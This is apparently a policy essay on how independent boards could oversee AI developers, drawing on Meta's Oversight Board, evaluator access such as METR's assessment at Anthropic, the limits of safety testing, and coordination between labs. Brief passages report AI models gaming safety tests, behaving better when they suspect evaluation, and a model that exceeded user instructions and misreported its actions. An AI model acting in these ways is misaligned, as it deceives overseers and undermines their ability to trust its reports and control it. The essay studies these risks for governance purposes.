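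Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to select the other founding members. That gave the company a lot of influence over the original board, but the influence fades as members reach their term limits.

The trustees have much less protection from Meta than the members do. Under the trust agreement, Meta appoints the individual trustees and picks their chair. Without giving a reason, it can also tell a trustee to resign during the last six months of a term or the first months of a renewed one. A long-serving trustee can therefore be told to resign in this way during at least one year out of every three.

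Members who want another three-year term need the approval of the trustees, who can stay on only if Meta does not object. Members cannot be removed for their decisions, but the charter's section on terms has no equivalent rule for renewal. Nothing on the public record shows Meta using its influence over trustees to get rid of a troublesome member, and doing so would be slow and uncertain. Still, a company designing a board for AI should protect whoever controls the members' seats as well as the members. The agreement lets Meta permanently give up any of its powers in writing, so it could make its own trustees more secure at any time.

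### Cases and information

By the time of the 2022 contribution, the Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals from users and could choose among them. Meta therefore cannot keep an embarrassing type of post off the board's agenda simply by declining to refer such posts.

The board can comment on a broad policy question when a case raises it, but Meta decides whether to consult the board before changing a policy. Platformer reported in April 2026 that Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had slowed in recent months. The board's remit can grow only if Meta agrees. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), in late 2025 the board was preparing its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts. That was five years after the board began work, although losing an account is usually worse for a user than losing a post.

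The board depends heavily on Meta for information. Under the charter, it may ask for whatever it reasonably needs to decide a case. Meta has also briefed members on how its moderation systems work, including non-public details. These briefings help the board ask better questions, but they have also given Meta a reason to keep the board away from other companies, as became clear when the board tried to work on AI.

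### Who can close the board

Meta cannot abolish the board on its own, because closing the company that runs it also requires the individual trustees' agreement. Changing the charter requires Meta's consent and majorities of both the trustees and the members. Each side can therefore veto changes, but Meta's veto is stronger because the board will run out of money if nobody acts.

Even the board's binding decisions depend on Meta keeping a promise. In the trust agreement, Meta commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual pieces of content, and it has also made that commitment in public. It seems doubtful that a user could sue the company for breaking it. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critique in a Harvard law journal, describes the board as existing "at the whim of its creator" and says that its decisions technically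 bind no one.

That describes the law fairly but is too pessimistic about practice. Aswad and colleagues write that Meta has kept its promise to carry out the rulings. Breaking it over a single post would cause a scandal and gain the company almost nothing. Since keeping the promise has done Meta little harm, its record is weak evidence of what a company would do if a ruling seriously hurt its business.

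### Five years of decisions

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge in their proposals for AI companies that this figure is the board's own count.

Some of the changes were useful. Aswad and colleagues credit the board with getting Meta to tell users which rule they had broken, create a protocol for wars and other crises, and offer some users an alternative to a penalty for a first minor violation. They also say the board pushed Meta to get better at detecting breast cancer posts, after its algorithms had removed some for nudity because they could not recognise the context.

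Turner reports that after the board's advice, Meta improved its notices to users whose posts it had restricted because a government reported them as illegal. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, approaching 100%. This helps people who would otherwise not have known that a government was involved, though the figures come from Meta.

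The 75% figure is harder to interpret. It combines full and partial adoption, and it gives small changes the same weight as large ones. A company that grants eight requests for clearer notices and refuses two that would cost it serious advertising revenue can report an 80% adoption rate without having accepted any real constraint. It might also have made some of the changes anyway. Meta reports on 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, but Meta and the board both have reasons to want the experiment to look successful. An outside researcher could do better by checking whether each change happened, how much it cost Meta and whether Meta had already planned it.

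Critics also complain that the board is slow and hears too few cases. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that a decision can take months and that the board hears a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. It puts Meta's total payments to the board at more than $280 million. Divided by 200 decisions, that is about $1.4 million each, but a ruling costs less than that because the money also paid for recommendations and research. Most of the board's value would have to come from changes that affect many users at once.

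### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people from abuse. The company would also stop looking for many kinds of violation and wait for users to report them. These were probably the largest changes to moderation since the board's creation, and Meta made them without consulting it. One of the board's co-chairs said they had come as a surprise.

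The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 advocacy groups, fact-checkers and other organisations, wrote an open letter urging the board's members to resign (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*). The coalition argued that the board had "no real power" and was hiding Meta's disregard for human rights, and that a mass resignation would increase public pressure on the company. Members of Congress called the board toothless.

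The members stayed, and the co-chairs said they would study the changes, keep issuing binding decisions and make recommendations that Meta would have to respond to. The board could review some of the new rules through its cases. Paolo Carozza, then a board member and later a co-chair, told Engadget (*The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*) that the board was already working on the rewritten policy on hateful conduct.

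In April 2025 the board publicly criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not disclosing whether it had first examined their effects on human rights (The A.V. Club, *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*). It asked Meta to assess the consequences in countries at war or in crisis. It also asked Meta to report results every six months on Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced the fact-checkers (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). Meta did not bring back the fact-checkers.

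Resigning would have been a clearer protest. The resignations at Axon drew attention to its drone plan but ended its ethics board. A mass resignation at Meta would have left users with no outside body to restore their posts, and it probably wouldn't have changed Zuckerberg's mind. Staying also had a drawback, because Meta could keep citing an independent board while leaving it out of the most important decisions.

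Meta had decided alone to adopt Community Notes, but it asked the board for an opinion on extending the system to the rest of the world. The board accepted the request later in 2025 and warned of risks to human rights in March 2026. In September, after Meta announced tests in parts of Latin America, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded with a public statement.

The members' secure terms worked as intended, because members criticised Meta sharply and kept their seats. But they had no right to advance notice of the changes, and a board at an AI developer would need that right.

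### The board's interest in AI

As Meta's support weakened, the board looked for work with AI companies. In the autumn of 2025 it began talks with Meta about changing its governing documents so that it could advise these companies. Some had privately said they were open to the idea, according to Engadget's source. Carozza described the board's discussions with them in December as "really preliminary". None had publicly shown interest, and by mid-April 2026 Meta had not agreed to the changes.

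Meta's hesitation is understandable, because board members know confidential details of its systems and would be advising its competitors. But it is awkward for a supposedly independent body to need Meta's consent before taking on AI companies as clients, especially since Meta had encouraged it to find other sources of money. The trust agreement defines the trust's purpose as "content governance" on online platforms, which might cover what a chatbot is allowed to say, but probably not whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported at the end of May that it was still undecided whether the board could work with AI companies.

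The board could study publicly available AI models without Meta's permission. In July it published tests of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) saw the report as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta, but the companies had no duty to respond to it.

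Several members have also published proposals for how AI companies should be overseen. They have more practical experience of oversight than almost anyone, but they also have a financial interest in it. If an AI company adopted their model, the board or its members would be obvious candidates for the work, and their present employer might stop paying them in 2028. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, especially where they describe the board as a success.

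Yoshino and Lemos ask AI companies for bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they want:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from many parts of the world
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change
- a clear division between binding decisions and advisory recommendations, with a public response from the company to both.

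They also think an overseer should control its own membership and judge the company by standards the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this purpose.

Their list is sensible, but Meta's board shows where it needs to be stricter. A company that funds its board irrevocably cannot take the money back, but it can refuse to pay more. Fixed terms help members less if the company can replace the people who renew them. The board's remit cannot adapt very far if the company can veto every change. An AI company could adopt nearly everything on the list and still leave its board in the same position as Meta's in spring 2026.

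Suzanne Nossel, another member, similarly criticised Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, for having no enforcement mechanism and not recognising the rights of Claude's users. Yoshino and Lemos endorse her criticism. A company could write admirable principles and then be the only judge of whether it had kept them. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), published in September, draws on her experience at Meta's board to consider what oversight of frontier AI would need. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens because he knew he would want to steer towards them. A developer would likewise have to give up some control before it had a profitable model waiting for release.

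On October 1 the board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the people building AI. By then AI developers were discussing a shared standards body of their own, so there was a real chance that someone would build a new overseer without the board's model or members.

### Can a board judge the company that pays for it?

The most common objection to all these proposals is that nobody can fairly judge a company while taking its money. The argument has four steps:

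1. The company pays for the board.
2. The company can therefore use money to reward or punish the board.
3. The members, or the people they rely on, care enough about the money for it to affect their decisions.
4. A board whose decisions are affected in this way cannot judge the company.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, but the money still comes from the company. A government that paid instead might want the board to favour its political aims, and a rival company might want it to be harsh on Meta. Even a board independent of both, as Just Security recommends, would need someone to fund it.

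But paying a body does not always give the payer power over it. American federal judges regularly rule against the government that pays them, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's salary while the judge is in office. The danger is the payer's discretion over future payments. Meta has no discretion over money already in the trust, but almost complete discretion over any further funding. The objection is therefore much stronger against Meta's board in 2026, with its funding running out in 2028, than in 2022, when Meta had just promised another $150 million.

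Some members probably care about the money more than others. Many have other careers, and a tenured law professor can annoy Meta without risking their livelihood. The board's full-time staff have more to lose, as the expected layoffs showed. They do much of the research, so pressure on them could affect the board's work even if no member were afraid of Meta. An article in Lawfare argues that independent committees have not worked when they operate only at board level, and calls for safeguards within a company's teams as well. Protection against removal should cover a board's staff as well as its members.

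The last step of the argument goes too far. Meta's board has overruled the company many times and said publicly that its largest policy change was rushed. It also criticised Meta's cross-check programme, under which posts by some prominent users stayed up for days during extra review, even after Meta had identified them as breaking the rules. Taking Meta's money did not prevent the board from criticising it. It is much more plausible that a board which depends on the company for its next budget will be somewhat softer than it would otherwise be, especially when a decision would cost the company a lot. The board's published criticisms cannot rule that out, since nobody can see the criticisms it decided not to make.

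The company's power to choose who judges it is a separate and often worse problem. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers pick their own safety auditors because this creates a conflict of interest. An auditor competing for business has to worry about losing the client to someone more lenient. Meta cannot replace its board with a friendlier one after a ruling it dislikes, so the board faces less of this pressure than an ordinary auditor does.

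### Posts and models

Even if Meta's board were perfectly independent, its experience with posts might not carry over to AI. Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance but think the principles for restraining private power apply well to both. They are right about fixed terms and protected funding, which would help any board. Their argument is weaker if it relies on the board's rulings on posts to show that a company would obey an order not to release a model.

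The biggest difference between Meta's board and one overseeing an AI developer is the cost of obeying it. Meta loses almost nothing when it restores a photograph on the board's orders. An AI developer ordered to delay a major model would lose far more, in sales and in customers who leave for competitors. Meta's good record of obeying the board is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an order to delay a model.

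Meta's Oversight Board normally reviews a post after Meta has acted on it, and Meta can restore the post if removing it was a mistake. The delay is unfair to the user, but the harm is usually limited. A board reviewing an AI model, however, would have to decide before the release, often within weeks. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, no later ruling could retrieve the copies.

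The two jobs also require different people. Anyone who knows the language and the context can read a post and form an opinion about it. Judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack depends on long technical tests, and a panel made up mainly of lawyers, journalists and former politicians would need expert help to find flaws in those tests.

An AI oversight board would have one advantage over Meta's, because a frontier developer releases few enough major models that a well-staffed board could examine every one. Meta's users produce far more disputes than 20 people could decide, so its board has to choose a few and hope that Meta applies the lessons elsewhere. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, doubted that Meta's board could keep up as AI multiplied the volume of content. In Bhattacharya's *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, she said it would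 need more members or stronger support, and faster procedures for emergencies.

Meta's January 2025 changes are a closer precedent for a model release than any board ruling on a post, because they affected a huge number of people, they mattered to the company's strategy, and the chief executive wanted them. Meta made them without asking its board. An AI developer that copied Meta's arrangement exactly could release its next model without asking its board, which could then only review individual complaints about it.

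Meta's model would fit those complaints quite well. A user might object that a chatbot refuses to criticise a dictator, or that a company closed an account unfairly. Such disputes involve particular people and examples that outsiders can read, and the company can correct most of its mistakes. A board like Meta's could handle them. A different body, with technical staff and a right to examine models in advance, could decide on releases.

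## Standards and evidence: what a board judges by and what it can see

A board that decides whether a company may release a model needs a rule for how much danger is too much, because otherwise its members can offer only their personal opinions. It also needs a way to get facts independently of the company, or it can apply the rule only to what the company chooses to tell it.

### Where a board can get its rules

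A board could use rules that the company wrote, a body of law, or technical standards that experts have agreed on.

The companies' own safety frameworks are the most detailed of these standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve include safeguards for released models, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had set no such thresholds, so a board at one of those companies would have to decide for itself when a model had become dangerous.

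Some companies also write a constitution for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude could help a board judge whether the model had treated a user badly. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, since a well-behaved model can still be dangerous if someone steals it or gets around its safeguards.

The weakness of a company's own rules is that the company can change them. Under the version of OpenAI's framework in that comparison, a model reaches the High threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a novice with those tools had a 1% chance of success, and each year's new model added three percentage points. After five years the chance would be 16%, clearly a meaningful increase. But if OpenAI changed "2021" to "the previous year", it would compare each model only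 with the last one. It would find an increase of three points each time, and could conclude each time that the model was below the threshold.

That edit is hypothetical, but all twelve frameworks provide for updates, and OpenAI was revising its own in August 2026. Laws in California and the European Union require frameworks but leave companies a lot of freedom over the thresholds. A board could protect itself by requiring its consent to any change, or by judging each model under the rules that applied when its training began.

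Meta's Oversight Board judges by international human rights law, which the company cannot rewrite. That law suits disputes over posts because courts have considered free expression for decades, but no court has worked out how much help with a pathogen is too much for an AI system to give.

Governments can write more specific rules, but a board may not be able to read them. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

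Technical standards could be both public and specific, but the ones a board most needs don't exist yet. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a draft standard on AI testing that avoids prescribing test methods because they are changing so fast. In July 2026 a group of ten governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), issued guidance for outside evaluators, but it covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do.

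Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Models may do well on published tests of good behaviour only because their training taught them to game those tests.

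Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting anyway by having developers make specific safety claims and having outsiders try to prove them wrong. For example, a company might claim that its monitors cover every AI agent working inside the company, and an evaluator could look for an agent that they miss. This would give a board a testable claim instead of a vague assurance, though it would not tell the board how much risk is acceptable.

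### What a board would have to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss the company's procedures, such as how staff respond when a model does something alarming, which can matter as much as the model itself. To judge a release properly, a board or its experts would need to see at least:

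- unreleased models, including versions that the company uses but may never sell
- full test results, with failed tests and the settings that produced them
- records of internal use, covering what the models may do and who is watching them
- incident reports in their original form, including those that engineers thought were minor
- staff who disagree with management's conclusion, in private

The last of these takes the least effort and is probably the easiest to overlook. A summary of the company's tests will usually give one conclusion, even if three of the ten people who ran them thought it was wrong. Those three could tell a board in half an hour where to look for problems.

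### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Companies have traditionally decided how much of this evidence to show anyone. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), endorsed outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets a company decide that one is not appropriate.

Evaluators have tried to set firmer terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that evaluate AI. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to the nonprofit's *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor.

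In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, the Forum published an open letter on the terms. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It contains five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on their findings.
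2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. The company does not retaliate, and evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report.
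5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

An evaluator's right to speak directly to the board matters most for oversight. Without it, an evaluator could report a serious problem to a manager, who could then describe it to the board as minor.

The Forum's critics doubt that its members are independent enough to set these terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the Forum's twelve members and the AI industry. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The check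 would not catch a company that offered an evaluator a much better-paid job during an evaluation.

The gap over job offers looks real and easy to close by requiring evaluators to disclose offers and to wait before joining the company. The broader complaint about ties to industry is harder to act on, because few people understand how a frontier developer works without having spent time at or near one. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' fear that a harsh report will lose them future access. Disclosure does not help much with that fear. Having the company's oversight board choose the evaluators would help more, because management could not then drop them.

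Companies have only partly met the letter's conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require some redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

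### METR at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If each model helps build the next one faster, safety staff and outside overseers have less time to examine each one.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more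 access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models and was not given the chance.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

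METR also had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. It reported that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. That analysis would be especially useful for predicting the next year of AI progress.

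Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There is a good reason for the redactions, since a public guide to speeding up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same secrets are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's lead. The Forum's letter would probably allow many of the redactions, because it lets companies protect critical intellectual property.

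The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself said. Members of an oversight board could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality, without revealing anything to other developers. They could also review the redactions and say publicly whether each one was justified. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, or the directors it appoints, could do this without a change in the law.

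### Just under two

The assessment also shows that a rule can be hard to separate from the evidence for it. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

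In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

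Nobody can measure the speed of AI research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A board that read only the public report might have thought the threshold was far away, when the company could not tell whether it had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

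A board could have made this dispute less important by telling Anthropic in advance to act as if it had crossed the threshold once the plausible range included two. The company would then have had no reason to argue over small differences in the estimate, and at worst would have prepared its safeguards a few months earlier than necessary.

### How much a test can prove

Even with full access, a board will usually have weaker evidence than its members would like. Suppose a model attempts nothing dangerous in 300 independent tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of dangerous attempts could still be as high as about 1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that could mean 10,000 dangerous attempts daily. The board could ask for 30,000 tests instead. If those also found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.01%, or 100 attempts a day.

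That arithmetic also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, among the reasons not to rely on final tests. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, running 30,000 tests instead of 300 may only make the board more confident in a wrong answer.

The model may also change after the tests. A developer can train it further, connect it to new tools or loosen a safeguard that annoys customers, and the board would then have approved a different product from the one in use. A sensible approval would name the version, tools and safeguards that the board examined, and lapse if the developer changed any of them substantially.

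Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. *wunan's shortform* reports that an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, described all of the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. A low score on a hard test is fairly good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but once models score highly, the company has to argue for safety in some other way.

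Evidence about an AI system often consists of people's impressions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Impressions can also badly mislead a board member who hears nothing else. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for a training run to finish.

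Companies and evaluators also tend to report less uncertainty than they have. METR's main analysis of test scores estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR published both ranges, but a slide for directors might show only the 1.9 estimate.

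Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how and in what context they measured it, and why the method suits the purpose, so that readers can judge how far the result generalises. A board could refuse to consider any test result that lacks these details.

### Part-time members and expert staff

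Most board members could not do this work themselves. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of full-time work by specialists, and it covered one question about one company. A board member working two days a month would need more than five years to put in the same time.

Part-time members therefore depend on briefings, which the company usually writes. These can mislead even if nobody lies, because the people preparing them decide which tests to mention, which doubts to raise and how to describe a near miss. They may also have spent a year building the model and honestly believe it is ready. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can ask for more information, but they first have to know what is missing.

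Even a handful of expert staff who answered only to the board would help a lot. They could read the raw results before the company's briefing and send the members a list of questions. They could rerun an important analysis with different assumptions, as METR did, and talk to the engineers who disagreed. They would also remember what the company promised at the last release, which members who meet the company only every few months might forget.

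Expert staff would bring their own problems. AI companies can pay them far more than a board can, so some would hope for a job at the company they were checking. Board members might also come to rely on their staff as heavily as they had relied on management. That is still an improvement, because the board can replace its own staff but not the company's.

A board could save money by using evaluators who already work inside the company, as long as they report directly to the board. But access alone is not evidence, as Brookings points out in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a similar point in remarks reported by EconoTimes, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. The board would still need at least one or two people of its own who could tell when an evaluator's conclusions went beyond the data.

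## Coordination: why separate boards can each do their job and still fail together

Two rival developers could each have an oversight board with real powers, expert staff and members with secure positions, and both boards could still approve releases they thought premature. Each might reason that a delay at its company would send customers to the rival without keeping a dangerous model off the market. In a coordination problem like this, each party's best choice depends on what the others do, so all can end up worse off than if they had acted together.

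### Two companies and a month of safety work

Suppose each company has a model that needs another month of safety work. Each board must decide whether its company waits or releases now, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and combine everything a board cares about, including the company's income and the public's safety. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

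| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both boards would like both companies to wait. But if A waits alone it gets nothing, because B takes its customers and exposes the public to a rushed model anyway. Let p be the probability that A's board assigns to B waiting. Waiting is worth 4p to A, while releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so waiting is better only if p exceeds two thirds. A board that put the chance at 60% would release. If B's board made the same estimate about A, the companies would get 2 each instead of 4, although neither board had misjudged its own model or neglected its duty.

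If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because customers who switch during that month stay for years, releasing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Waiting would then be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. A's board should therefore release even if it is certain that B will wait.

Game theorists call the version with 3 a stag hunt and the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the companies need assurance. If an inspector whom both trust confirms that B has stopped, A does better by stopping too. In a prisoner's dilemma, A could still get 5 by releasing after hearing the same news, so the companies need enforcement, such as a fine for releasing early. A fine worth between one and two points would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a larger one would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

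Companies that face each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce a bargain without a regulator. Suppose B would never wait again after one early release by A. A would then gain one point now and lose two in every later round, so it would gain nothing overall by releasing early as long as each round had at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. The bargain would break down if cheating were hard to detect, or if one early release could decide the race.

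Which game the companies are really playing depends on facts that a board could investigate:

- how long customers stay with the company that releases first
- whether a month's lead grows, because the better model speeds up work on the next one
- how much of the damage from an accident the company responsible would have to pay for
- how soon a rival would notice an early release and respond

A lead that feeds on itself is the most worrying possibility, given METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

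The companies' public statements do not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a stag hunt could say this and mean it, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also say it, since it too prefers a joint pause (4) to no pause (2), and then be tempted to cheat. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training for six months. The letter gave labs no assurance that others would pause and no means of enforcement. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

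Developers sometimes hold back a model on their own, as OpenAI did in September 2026. With the payoffs above, no company would do that if it expected its rival to release. But tests had found that OpenAI's model could exceed a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Those faults also made it a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Coordination matters more when a model endangers people who aren't its customers, such as one that might satisfy everyone paying for it but could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

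The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will wait. Suppose there are five developers, and a single early release would spoil the benefit of waiting. If each of a company's four rivals is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all four wait is about 66%.

### How approvals combine

Boards' decisions also interact when several boards review the same model or similar ones. If five boards each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so at least one is wrong about 41% of the time. How much that matters depends on the rule for combining their decisions.

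| Approvals needed | Unsafe model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Competing developers can accidentally create a rule that nobody would choose, under which any one approval is enough. If five companies each have their own board and a similar unsafe model, one board's mistaken approval is enough to let such a model onto the market. The same happens if a company can keep trying verifiers until it finds a lenient one.

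Requiring all five approvals almost eliminates unsafe releases, but it also blocks two in five safe models, some of which would have been useful. Companies would soon look for ways around the requirement.

A majority rule looks far better than either, but only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewers who read the same company briefing or rely on the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistake. If shared evidence has a 5% chance of making an unsafe model look safe to everyone, at least 5% of unsafe models will pass even when all five reviewers must approve. Giving the reviewers different evidence or methods may therefore help more than adding a sixth reviewer.

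### What the boards would have to agree on and share

Boards that wanted to halt releases together would need to agree on when a model is too dangerous. Some developers have set no threshold, and even two careful boards could disagree about where to set one. If one accepts a 1% chance of a serious accident and the other accepts 3%, only the stricter board will stop a model with a 2% risk, and its company will lose business as a result.

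Vague thresholds provide little assurance either. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter defines neither a suitable project nor what counts as close. It gives only a typical condition that "might" apply, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival therefore could not safely rely on the promise when planning a delay.

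Trade secrets make evidence harder to share. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on publicly released ones. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Commercial secrecy seems at least as likely, since a competitor can learn a lot about a company's plans from an unreleased model.

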